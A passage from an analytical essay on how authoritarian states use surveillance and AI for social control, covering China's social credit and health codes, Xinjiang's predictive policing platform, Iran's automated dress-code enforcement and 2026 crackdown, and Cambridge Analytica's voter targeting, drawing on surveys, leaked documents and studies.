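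Part of the reason may be that people don't know about the system's political uses. Xu, Kostka and Cao tested this in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), with an experiment on 750 students at three universities. They randomly divided the students into four groups. One group read about the system keeping order, for instance by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about it punishing someone who had criticised the government. A third read about both, and a control group read about neither.

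The students' average support for social credit was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered it by 12%, or roughly 0.9 points, while reading about public order did not raise it. The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media, perhaps because the information surprised them more. Of 646 state news items about social credit that the researchers read, 2.8% were negative, and just one contained a sentence about possible political repression.

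Most of the support remained even after the bad news. The students attended elite universities, so a survey of farmers or factory workers might give a different result. Xu and colleagues also surveyed 2,028 internet users nationwide and found more support among those who had learned about the system from state media. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who already trust the government may choose to watch its news.

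Fear may distort all of these answers. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter and their team used a list experiment in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* In a list experiment, researchers ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some of the lists include an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference in the average count shows what share of people agree with it. Wachtel (2024) reports in *When Chinese citizens are surveyed anonymously, support for party and government plummets* that support for the party and its policies fell sharply with this extra anonymity. Surveys may similarly overstate approval of social credit.

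The 12% drop is harder to attribute to caution, since students in every group had reason to be careful. Reading about a citizen punished for criticism might have made students less willing to criticise the system in the next question, in which case the true drop was larger.

### The health code

During the Covid pandemic, China used *health codes* to control each person's movements. From 2020, residents carried a code on their phones that was green, yellow or red, depending on things like their test results and where they had been. Guards and shop staff checked it at the door. A change of colour could keep someone out of a train station or confine them to their home.

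The health code was much closer to the popular picture of social credit than the actual social credit system was, because it covered almost everyone, changed quickly, and had immediate effects. But it assigned colours using rules about infection risk and did not infer what people thought. Two people with the same test results and travel history were supposed to get the same colour.

China's health code system made many mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that healthy people were given red codes and quarantined without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Looser rules would have let more infected people through. Any police force that tries to predict who is dangerous faces the same trade-off.

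### The bank depositors of Henan

In April 2022, several small rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. That June, depositors tried to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Their health codes turned red, which kept them from moving around freely, although they had no known link to an outbreak. The city's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were not in Zhengzhou, and punished five officials.

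The officials needed only a list of customers to choose these people, not a model of each citizen, because anyone with money stuck in one of the banks had an obvious reason to protest. They also didn't need to change anyone's mind, because the depositors, though as angry as before, couldn't get to the protest.

But the red codes only delayed the protest, and the local government then turned to violence and repayments. On 10 July hundreds of depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, and men in plain clothes beat some of them and dragged them away. Within days the authorities announced they would start repaying people with smaller deposits.

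The case also shows why a system like this might make enforcers more reliable. Turning away a traveller with a red code is easy for a station guard, who may not know or care why the code is red. He is much less likely to refuse than a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd. By splitting repression into thousands of small, dull tasks, a government could avoid some of the confrontations in which its forces might disobey. In this case, though, the depositors came anyway, and the government still needed men willing to beat them, including pensioners.

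### The White Paper protests

The Henan scandal showed people across China that officials could use a health measure against anyone who inconvenienced them. Anger at the Covid rules grew for other reasons too, including long lockdowns and lost income. In October 2022 banners attacking the lockdowns and the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In late November ten people died in an apartment fire in Urumqi, in western China, and many believed that lockdown barriers had slowed their rescue.

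Protests followed in several cities. They became known as the White Paper protests because people held up blank sheets of paper. The sheets had no forbidden words for censors to search for, but people still understood the message. Some protesters made political demands as well as objecting to the Covid rules.

On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Surveillance had not stopped the crowds from gathering, but it could still help the police find individuals afterwards.

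Anastasopoulos and Lian take the sequence to show that rigid automated control builds up grievances until the government has to loosen control suddenly. The protests probably did matter, since the biggest relaxation came within two weeks of them. But the policy was already in trouble because the economy was struggling, local governments were running out of money for testing, and the new variants spread too fast for the old rules to contain. The government had begun easing some measures on 11 November, before the protests. The protests more likely sped up the change than caused it alone. Nobody can say how much the red codes in Henan contributed, because a lockdown without health codes would also have made people furious.

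### Control by rules and control by persuasion

Neither social credit nor the health code meets any of the three conditions for a new kind of control. The courts and the Henan officials worked from debts and bank accounts, so they did not uncover hidden beliefs. They used standard penalties and did not tailor them to individuals to make them more effective. Software took over some of ticket clerks' work, but people still checked codes, judged debtors and broke up the crowd in Zhengzhou.

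Control by rules can nonetheless be very effective when a government knows exactly whom it wants to stop and what it wants to stop them from doing. The builder who owes money also knows that paying will end the penalty. Someone punished for disloyalty can't end it as easily, because anyone can fake praise for the party.

Rules are weaker against a crowd that nobody can list in advance. The Henan depositors could be listed because they all had accounts at the same few banks, but the people who held up blank paper in November had no such record in common, and many had probably never protested before. Turning every health code in Shanghai red might have kept them at home, but it would also have shut down the city and given all its residents a shared grievance.

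That shared complaint is the main disadvantage of rules compared with tailoring. When a government imposes the same restriction on millions of people, each knows that the others are suffering from it too. In Kuran's model of revolt, this makes it easier for people to guess that others would join them. Tailored pressure could be harder to rally against. In Henan, for example, officials might have quietly offered early repayment to the retired teacher who ran the depositors' chat group, and warned another member that a protest could cost her son his government job. The group might then have broken up, with no common grievance to unite it. The officials would have needed to know who led the group, what each person feared and who would accept a deal, none of which they could have learned from a list of bank customers.

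## Predictive policing in Xinjiang and the rest of China

Officials would have needed to know a great deal about each member of the Henan depositors' group to break it up quietly. Police in Xinjiang, a region in China's far north-west, have tried to collect that much information about everyone who lives there. They feed it into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a computer system that selects people for officers to investigate. This is *predictive policing*, which means using data to guess who will cause trouble.

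About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. After riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009 and a market bombing there in 2014, the government began a crackdown it described as counter-terrorism. By 2019, when Human Rights Watch published *China's Algorithms of Repression*, up to one million people were in "political education" camps, according to credible estimates.

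Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used with the platform. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app to see what tasks it gave officers. The researchers had no password, so they could not see how the central computers selected people. Some of this information appears in leaked bulletins from June 2017, in which the regional Communist Party command passed the platform's results to local officials.

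### What the platform collected

The platform linked its data to each person's identity card number. It collected some of this data automatically from street cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe their identity cards before filling up. Devices called wifi sniffers recorded the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints also had gates that read identifying numbers from people's phones without notifying them.

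Officials entered other data by hand, including each person's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour, bank account, religious status and relatives' phone numbers. From 2014 the government sent 200,000 officials to visit people at home, and a later programme required officials to stay regularly in Muslim families' houses.

The app's menus and code show what counted as suspicious. It listed 51 internet tools, among them WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship. Other signs included:

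- using an unusual amount of electricity;
- driving a car registered to someone else;
- having a phone that disappeared from the network;
- staying abroad "too long";
- donating to a mosque;
- rarely talking to the neighbours and avoiding the front door;
- being related to someone who had just got a new phone number.

### From an alert to a camp

If a family's electricity use jumps, the platform sends an officer a "mission" with the dates and meter readings. The officer visits and either picks an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, building work, farming, or tools with no reasonable household use, or records that there is no explanation. He then decides whether the police should investigate further.

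When the platform recognised someone at a checkpoint, the app gave one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after police released him from detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Officers told him that the list changed every day and that he had better stay at home.

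Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the Integrated Joint Operation Platform sent local governments in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons", according to one of the leaked documents, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017).

| What happened to them | People |
|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 |
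| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 |
| Detained as criminal suspects | 706 |

The bulletin does not account for the remaining 419. Officials sent 87% of the people on the list to a camp or a cell, excluding those they could not yet detain. At that week's pace, the four prefectures would have sent more than 800,000 people to camps in a year, although the week may have been unusually busy. The list had about five times as many names as the Stasi had operational cases in a typical year of the 1980s.

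The party command still complained of "mediocre handling" and ordered officials to track down everyone they had missed. Some of these people had moved away and others were dead, with someone else using their documents.

### Belief or crude signs

Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to work through simple rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's owner. It could not tell whether the central computers also used more sophisticated methods, but the bulletins suggest they often did not. An ordinary database search could produce the lists described in two of them. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017), from the same party command, reports 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close an account at least three times. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had become foreign citizens and applied for Chinese visas.

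Bulletin No. 14 describes a slightly more advanced method, in which the platform could attach several tags to one person, and more tags meant a higher risk level and harsher treatment. The platform still only counted recorded facts and did not estimate what the person thought.

A few of the signs, such as donating to a mosque, were related to belief. But the platform could not tell whether a donor also wanted independence for Xinjiang, so an officer had to guess. The platform therefore did not detect beliefs that people hid. Officials also chose from the same few measures for everybody, so penalties were not tailored to what each person feared losing.

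The platform also needed many enforcers. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with it that their eyes were red. But the platform may also have made them more obedient, because the app recorded where officers were when they filed reports and scored them on the tasks they completed. An officer who quietly ignored his tasks would have been easy to spot, and the crackdown also targeted officials who seemed disloyal.

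### Whether police AI reduces protest

Outside Xinjiang, the best evidence on whether AI helps Chinese police concerns facial recognition. As with the Stasi's informants, simply comparing places would be misleading, because police buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem. It uses 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. It also uses 28,023 contracts between security agencies and makers of facial recognition software.

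The economists first tested whether unrest leads police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it. A third factor, such as fast economic growth, could still have caused both. To rule this out, the economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted from local weather, because weather affects whether people gather but gives police no direct reason to buy software. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

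They then tested whether the purchases reduce later unrest, again using the weather. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, some places had weather that made unrest likelier and others did not. If facial recognition works, such weather should cause less unrest where the police already own a lot of it. In the main estimate, with everything in standard deviations, the effect of the weather on unrest is

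0.92 − 0.23 × *A*,

where *A* is how far the prefecture's stock of police AI is above average. One standard deviation more AI therefore reduces the effect by a quarter. If the weather would have led to four extra incidents, police with that much more AI would see three. A large stock of both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by at least half, while cameras alone did nothing.

The main estimate is compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The police also chose how much AI to buy, so places with a lot of it may differ in other ways. In one of several checks on this, Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the result does not merely reflect modern, well-run local government. A remaining worry is that police who are good at surveillance may also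 be good at keeping protests out of the news, and so out of GDELT. The results were similar for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity, which makes this less likely.

Facial recognition probably does prevent some protests. It identifies faces in a crowd and follows people whom the police already suspect, neither of which requires a model of what anyone believes. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The police therefore need fewer enforcers, but they still need some. The economists do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

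### From general benefits to targeted arrests

Surveillance could also change how a government treats people who have never protested. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that a ruler who cannot identify his determined opponents spends money on things that benefit everyone, such as welfare and hospitals. This does not win over those opponents, but it keeps moderates content enough not to join them. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them, which is cheaper. The moderates have then lost their leaders, so he has less reason to keep spending money on their loyalty.

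Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that connects population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. When a petitioner on the blacklist books a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. Some places finished the first phase by 2005 and others finished later, so Xu could compare how their budgets changed.

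Counties that finished early went on to spend 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, courts and prosecutors, depending on the statistical method. Their welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county than in other counties, and they spent less on agriculture. Education spending did not clearly change.

The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties. Xu counted political prisoners using a United States government commission's database. The pilots led to roughly one extra political prisoner a year for every ten counties, on top of an earlier average of 1.3. The difference had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to hide.

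The evidence that surveillance leads to more arrests is stronger than the evidence that it replaces general benefits. The spending data cover only two years after the first phase. Areas in the camera pilots had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they otherwise would have, but no detectable change in the number of welfare centres or schoolchildren. Some of the other measures, such as a county's cotton output, are odd proxies for public benefits.

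If Xu is right, a ruler who relies on surveillance runs the risk that more people may be ready to follow the next organiser if the police fail to catch that person in time. A farmer who loses a subsidy, for example, has a new reason to dislike the government, but his police file will be unchanged.

### How repression spoils the data

A system that detects disloyalty has to learn from examples of it, but frightened people provide few. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". A censorship program, for instance, learns by comparing posts that censors removed with posts they allowed. If people stop criticising the government, or only hint at their criticism, the program has few clear examples to learn from.

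Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, reports that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell further when people began to express what they really thought in a crisis, which is when a government most needs the program to work. Harari argued the opposite, that machine learning favours dictators, but his argument was sweeping, as Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) notes, whereas Yang tested specific predictions.

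More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped. Yang and a co-author warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that information from democracies can improve AI that other governments use for repression. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers such data only a partial solution, because coded speech on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat may look nothing like political argument on X or Facebook.

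Yang's experiment concerns what people write, which is easy to falsify. The Xinjiang platform relied heavily on records of behaviour, such as petrol purchases and phone locations, and a year of those is much harder to fake. Trying to avoid tracking can also draw suspicion, because someone who leaves his phone at home may set off the alert for phones that have gone "off-grid". Someone whose phone has broken may set off the same alert, so treating evasion as a sign of guilt produces many more false positives.

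### The arithmetic of rare threats

Even with good data, a system that searches for rare threats will mostly flag harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a surveillance program that is 99% accurate and searches for the one person in 10,000 who is a real threat. In a population of 1,000,000, the program would correctly flag 99 of the 100 real threats. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be a real threat.

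The police can change how much evidence the program needs before it flags someone. Suppose a stricter setting reduces the false alarms to 1,000 but finds only 60 of the 100 threats. The list is much shorter, but it omits 40 dangerous opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's *calibration dilemma*. A loose setting angers innocent people and overloads the police, while a strict one gives the ruler a false sense of safety.

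They argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma, partly because threats will always be rare and partly because people change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for. Local police also distort the data, leaving incidents out of their reports when superiors want calm and exaggerating the danger when superiors want vigilance. In Xinjiang, the app scored officers on their performance, which gave them a strong incentive to find suspects.

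Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically out of reach, because the arithmetic depends on the error rate, which can fall. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, about half the people on its list would be real threats. Even the original list helps the police by narrowing the search from a million people to about 10,000. A second, unrelated check that was also 99% accurate would leave 98 threats and about 100 harmless people. In practice, two checks often make the same mistakes. For example, a man who visits his sick mother every night may look suspicious in both his phone records and his petrol purchases.

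The dilemma also assumes that a government wants to avoid detaining innocent people. In Xinjiang, any such concern was too weak to stop the detentions. If the government aimed to frighten a whole population or break up its religious life, detaining the wrong person did little to undermine that aim. No uprising followed, but the region was also full of checkpoints and police stations, so this can't be attributed to the platform alone.

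That approach would be much harder to extend to the whole country. A system that wrongly flagged 1% of China's 1.4 billion people would produce 14 million suspects, many of them relatives of soldiers, police officers and party members. Most citizens could feel safe while the government detained a minority far from the capital, but not if it started detaining people like them. Errors would matter less if the police only sent each suspect a message.

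False alarms may help a government for a while, because people who don't know what the system looks for will avoid anything that might set it off. A former Xinjiang resident told Human Rights Watch that people did not know which apps or web pages were illegal. Many interviewees said they avoided discussing anything of substance, even with family. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this fear rests partly on a bluff, which fails once people see the system make enough mistakes. The bluff seems more likely to fail when the penalty is a fine than when it is detention in a camp.

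### Language models in police work

The 2017 platform could count phone calls and petrol purchases but could do little with a conversation. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can analyse conversations, including the sarcasm and hints that defeated older censorship software. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset for training such a model to censor Chinese content. Xiao Qiang, a censorship researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates wanted to use language models for repression. *The Chinese Communist Party's AI* summarises a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that reached a similar conclusion and describes how the party uses these models to automate censorship.

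The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* (2026) claims that Chinese systems combine biometric, location and financial records. According to the article, cameras alert a censor when someone unfolds a banner, before anyone can read it, and software reports when several people the police have already flagged start moving along matching routes. The article gives few sources, so it is weak evidence of how widely police use such systems. AI could almost certainly do these things, though, since current models can process text, images and location records together.

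Language models would most immediately reduce the work police have to do. In Xinjiang, officers had to visit a home to find out why its electricity use had gone up. A language model could check the family's messages for a mention of a new heater, look for the receipt, and close the case in seconds. It could also summarise everything the police hold on a person, including whom he trusts and what he worries about. Such a summary would be much closer to a per-citizen model than a set of tags is, and Stasi officers needed this kind of file before they could plan a Zersetzung.

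Richer data should also reduce errors. Someone who complains about the leadership in private messages is a better suspect than someone who uses a lot of electricity. Yang's problem may also be smaller for models trained on text from around the world than for a program trained only on censored Chinese posts, though these models could still miss local codes.

It is much less clear that such a model could identify people who keep their opinions entirely to themselves. No published test shows how well any Chinese police system does this, and the police would struggle to test it themselves because they would need to know what a sample of silent citizens really think. A man in a camp will confess to disloyalty whether or not he is disloyal, so his confession would seem to confirm even a wrong prediction.

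Some projects also fail before anyone can test their accuracy. Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered a system called Pauk ("spider") to find activists in news reports and forecast protests. According to The Insider, the contractor never managed to build a stable version.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, which has found a rising number of incidents in China even as digital control has grown. This is consistent with the evidence on facial recognition, because there might have been even more protests without it, and the project may also have become better at finding them. Carrozza and colleagues point out that many of the protests are about unpaid wages, land seizures and demolished homes. Workers who have gone months without pay do not hide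 their anger, so the police do not need AI to detect it.

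## Iran: automated dress-code enforcement and the uprising of January 2026

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public with a headscarf, or *hijab*. Because violations are visible, officials can enforce the law by identifying each woman who breaks it and making her stop, without having to predict anything about her. After 2022 they tried to do both with cameras, a phone app and text messages to individual women.

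In September 2022 a young woman named Jina Mahsa Amini died in custody after police arrested her for allegedly breaking this law. Her death set off months of protest under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom". The United Nations Human Rights Council then appointed a team of investigators. Iran has never let them into the country, so they work from interviews, videos, court papers and copies of official messages.

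### From a number plate to a text message

The law is easiest to enforce in cars, because every car has a registered owner. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes Nazer, an app for police officers and approved members of the public. A user who sees a woman driving bareheaded enters the place, the time and the number plate. The app alerts the police and immediately texts the car's owner, warning that the police will impound the car if the message is ignored. A 2024 update extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport. Street cameras also film women in cars, and The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report on Oppression of Women in Iran* mentions texts that threaten fines.

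Repeat offenders could lose the use of their cars. In May 2025 the police texted one woman that they had identified her without a headscarf for the fifth time, according to the UN's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). She had 48 hours to use the police website to book her car into a police-approved car park for two weeks. If she didn't, the police would seize it.

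Officials can't identify a woman on foot by a number plate. In Isfahan, they reportedly combined cameras with contactless card readers and IMSI catchers, which imitate a mobile phone mast to identify nearby phones. A university in Tehran reportedly installed facial recognition at its gate. By May 2025, pedestrians in Tehran and Mashhad were also getting texts. Some messages went to a woman's father or husband and told him that a woman "assigned" to him had been seen bareheaded. They gave no time, place or evidence, and some women received one on a day they hadn't left home.

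These warnings were only slightly tailored. They used a woman's identity, her record and sometimes her family ties, but the penalty was much the same whether she drove to work every day or hardly drove at all. A text to her father might start a family quarrel or make him furious with the police, and nothing suggests that officials knew which to expect.

Officials also used the texts only to demand obedience. A woman could despise the law and keep her car, as long as she covered her hair. They made some attempts to change minds, such as a clinic in Tehran that would give teenage girls "scientific and psychological treatment" for removing the hijab, but these had little to do with the cameras.

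### Why many women stopped complying

There is no reliable figure for how many women obeyed. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that many across the country kept refusing to wear the headscarf. Officials' statements also suggest that refusal remained common. One official in Isfahan province counted more than 97,500 public warnings over the New Year holiday in March 2025, and that December the head of the judiciary was still ordering police, prosecutors and intelligence agencies to confront offenders. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the cameras did not end the defiance. The cameras may still have reduced it, since some women probably covered their hair when driving past one and took the scarf off afterwards.

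Women had reason to ignore a warning, partly because it often led to nothing. A human rights group counted at least 618 arrests in 2024 under the Noor plan, a nationwide police campaign against unveiled women. That count is surely incomplete and covers a different period from the Isfahan warnings, but arrests were so few compared with warnings that a woman could reasonably treat her first text as an empty threat.

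The government also hesitated. Parliament had passed a law with prison terms of up to ten years and fines of up to $12,000, due to take effect on 13 December 2024. The next day the Supreme National Security Council announced that it had suspended the law. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had promised before his election to ease enforcement, never signed it. The leadership may well have feared a repeat of the 2022 protests.

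The police warn women about dress-code violations privately, by text message, but any woman who goes out can see how many others are bareheaded. As in Kuran's protest cascades, each woman who stops complying makes the next one feel safer, and the police cannot reverse that with private warnings.

Officials responded by recruiting more people. In October 2025 an official in Tehran announced plans for 80,000 trained volunteers to watch for offenders. Global Issues' *Iran* (2025) cites reports that the morality police had recently returned to the streets. The authorities also closed at least 50 cafés, shops and other businesses that summer for serving unveiled women. Closing one café may persuade neighbouring owners, who could lose their livelihoods too, to turn unveiled women away themselves.

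### The last-mile problem

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still need people to carry out their threats, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The "last mile" is the delivery industry's term for the final stretch to a customer's door, often the most expensive part of the journey.

In Iran, reporting a woman through Nazer took seconds, but acting on the report required an officer willing to stop a car, argue with the driver and have the car towed, perhaps in front of a hostile crowd. An officer whose own sister went bareheaded might avoid the task. Tehran planned to install 15,000 more cameras by March 2026, which would have identified more offenders without adding officers to deal with them. Telling a woman to deliver her own car to the car park was an attempt to enforce the rules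 without sending an officer, and it worked only if she believed that someone would otherwise come for the car.

A government could also use AI to watch its enforcers. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, gives the example of a system that flags changes in a local official's spending or meetings, without relying on informants who have their own interests. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that such tools will root out officials who quietly delay, leak or refuse. Such monitoring seems most likely to work against laziness. An officer who skips half his assigned cars leaves a record, as officers in Xinjiang did. It would help much less if a whole regiment refused to fire, because the ruler would know at once anyway and would need another regiment to respond. Gunitsky separately considers replacing enforcers with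 machines.

### The uprising

On 28 December 2025, protests broke out after a sudden collapse of Iran's currency. The next day Pezeshkian called on officials to listen to the protesters. On 3 January the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that protest was justified but that "rioters" should be put in their place. By 7 January more than 40 people had reportedly died, at least five of them children, according to UN News (2026).

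The protests reached all 31 provinces, and many people were now demanding an end to the Islamic Republic. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, 2026) cites credible reports that the violence rose sharply soon afterwards, as millions took to the streets. On 9 January Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint".

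Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw security forces fire into crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. One Tehran hospital took in more than 200 injured people in an hour. Some protesters burned vehicles or vandalised buildings, including a mosque. A police commander said his men had used no firearms against protesters, but videos from a morgue south of Tehran showed bodies with gunshot wounds. A forensic doctor said on state television that the morgue had received more than 900 bodies in four days.

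By late January, the major cities were under heavily armed patrols and night curfews, and large protests appeared to have stopped, according to Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026).

### Counting the dead

Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of about ten, partly because they count different things. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) includes only killings the group could document, and the group believes the true number is much higher. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* cites a human rights news agency that separates confirmed deaths from those it is still investigating. The highest figures come from doctors' reports, described in The Spokesman-Review's *Iran protest deaths seen rising with one estimate topping 20,000*, and from Anastasopoulos and Lian, who cite no source for theirs.

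| Who gives the figure | Date (2026) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities | 21 January | 3,117 |
| Iran Human Rights | 22 January | At least 3,428 |
| Doctors, in The Spokesman-Review | 22 January | 20,000 or more |
| News agency, in UK government bulletin | 28 January | 6,221 confirmed, 17,091 under investigation |
| Rights group, in UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran report | February | Over 7,000 |
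| Anastasopoulos and Lian | April | Possibly over 30,000 |

The official total includes members of the security forces and labels 690 of the dead "rioters". If the news agency had confirmed every case it was investigating, its total would have passed 23,000, close to the doctors' figure. Human Rights Watch's *Iran's Internet Blackout Concealing Atrocities* (2026) explains that the shutdown severely hampered attempts to check these figures. Iran International (2026) reported that Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, said neither the official number nor the estimates in the tens of thousands could be verified. Even the lowest figure means that the security forces killed people on a scale that the earlier text messages had given no one reason to expect.

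### What surveillance contributed

The government had been tightening its control over individuals for months before the uprising. After a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, police announced that they had arrested 21,000 "suspects". The authorities also disabled the SIM cards of journalists and activists who had criticised the government online, which cut off their phone service and their access to banking and other services. Some had to delete their posts and publish praise for the government to get their cards back, so the penalty both targeted individual critics and pushed them into preference falsification.

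These measures may have silenced people who would otherwise have organised protests earlier. They did not prevent the uprising, which began with a fall in the currency that hurt almost everyone. A record of which women drove bareheaded would have helped little in finding the shopkeepers and workers who were about to protest.

At the height of the uprising, the government turned to methods that were not tailored to individuals. The shutdown affected supporters and opponents alike, and the police could not text warnings to anyone while the mobile network was down. The government's reasons for the shutdown included hiding the killings and making it harder for protesters to organise, but it would have had much less need to cut off the whole country if personal threats could have kept enough people at home.

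The regime could still enforce its orders because enough men were willing to shoot. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran describes no unit that refused to do so, whereas the Romanian army refused in 1989. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that exists to protect the regime, and its volunteer militia, the Basij, select for loyalty. Their members also had reason to expect rewards. On 31 December Khamenei promoted Ahmad Vahidi to deputy commander of the Guards, although UN investigators had held him responsible for abuses during the 2022 protests. The blackout may also have helped the regime, since soldiers with doubts could not learn whether soldiers elsewhere had disobeyed.

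Surveillance probably mattered most afterwards. More than 24,000 people had reportedly been arrested by 23 January, according to Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown* (2026), and a human rights group put the number above 50,000 by mid-February. The Guards' intelligence service said that security agencies had summoned at least 11,000 people. Officials had to identify these people before summoning them, and might have done so through cameras, phone records, informers or confessions.

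Some of the most useful records for surveillance could be used without AI. Geneva International Centre for Justice's *Crimes Against Humanity and the Human Rights Impact of External Military Strikes* mentions reports that the authorities confiscated hospital records for this purpose. A list of patients with shotgun pellets in their faces would identify protesters with few false positives. Officials also pressured bereaved families one at a time, threatening to bury victims in unknown places unless relatives kept quiet about the cause of death and said that "terrorists" had killed them. These threats were more closely tailored than any of the hijab texts because they exploited each family's wish to recover a relative's body.

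Some researchers think surveillance does much more to keep such regimes in power. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, name Iran among the states pushing these methods furthest, and argue that AI lets security forces search messages, bank records, location data and biometric sensors much faster than people could. An article in Lawfare goes further, calling AI surveillance effective at suppressing unrest and entrenching regimes. In Iran, by this argument, shooting protesters would clear a street for a night, but arrests and the fear of being identified would keep people from coming back. Someone filmed in a crowd on 8 January could not know whether the police would come for him in March. Even Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising someone whose picture the police already have.

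This is plausible, but the evidence for Iran is thin. Neither article traces an arrest in January to an AI system. If two million people protested, 50,000 arrests would be one in 40, so most protesters escaped arrest even though the authorities had weeks to look for them. Curfews, armed patrols and the memory of the killings would also have kept people at home. The shooting most likely ended the January protests, and surveillance then made new ones more dangerous to start. On 28 February, seven weeks after the shutdown, the United States and Israel began the airstrikes that killed Khamenei, so nobody can tell whether the arrests alone would have prevented another uprising that spring.

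## Cambridge Analytica and the targeting of voters by personality

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that advertised that it could win votes by matching messages to voters' personalities. It belonged to the British group SCL and shut down in 2018 amid a scandal over its use of Facebook data. Unlike the police in Iran, who could take away a woman's car if she ignored their texts, Cambridge Analytica could not punish voters, so it had to rely mostly on persuasion.

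### What the company had and what it sold

The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, who built an app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on a user's friends too, unless the friends had blocked this in their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that the app gathered data on up to 87 million people. In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell the data, or predictions based on it, to SCL, which eventually received records on about 30 million American voters.

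The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized computers and documents and tried to reconstruct what the staff had done. It reported its final findings in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). Staff had used names, birth dates and locations to match Kogan's records to files they already held. An entry might then contain a voter's address, age, voting record, likely party and predicted personality. Software added other scores, such as interest in the Bible or the National Rifle Association, and used the scores to group similar voters so that campaigns could target them with adverts.

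This was close to a per-citizen model, since it predicted the views of named people. But adverts aimed at clusters of similar voters are far cruder than the Stasi's plan for one pastor in Pankow.

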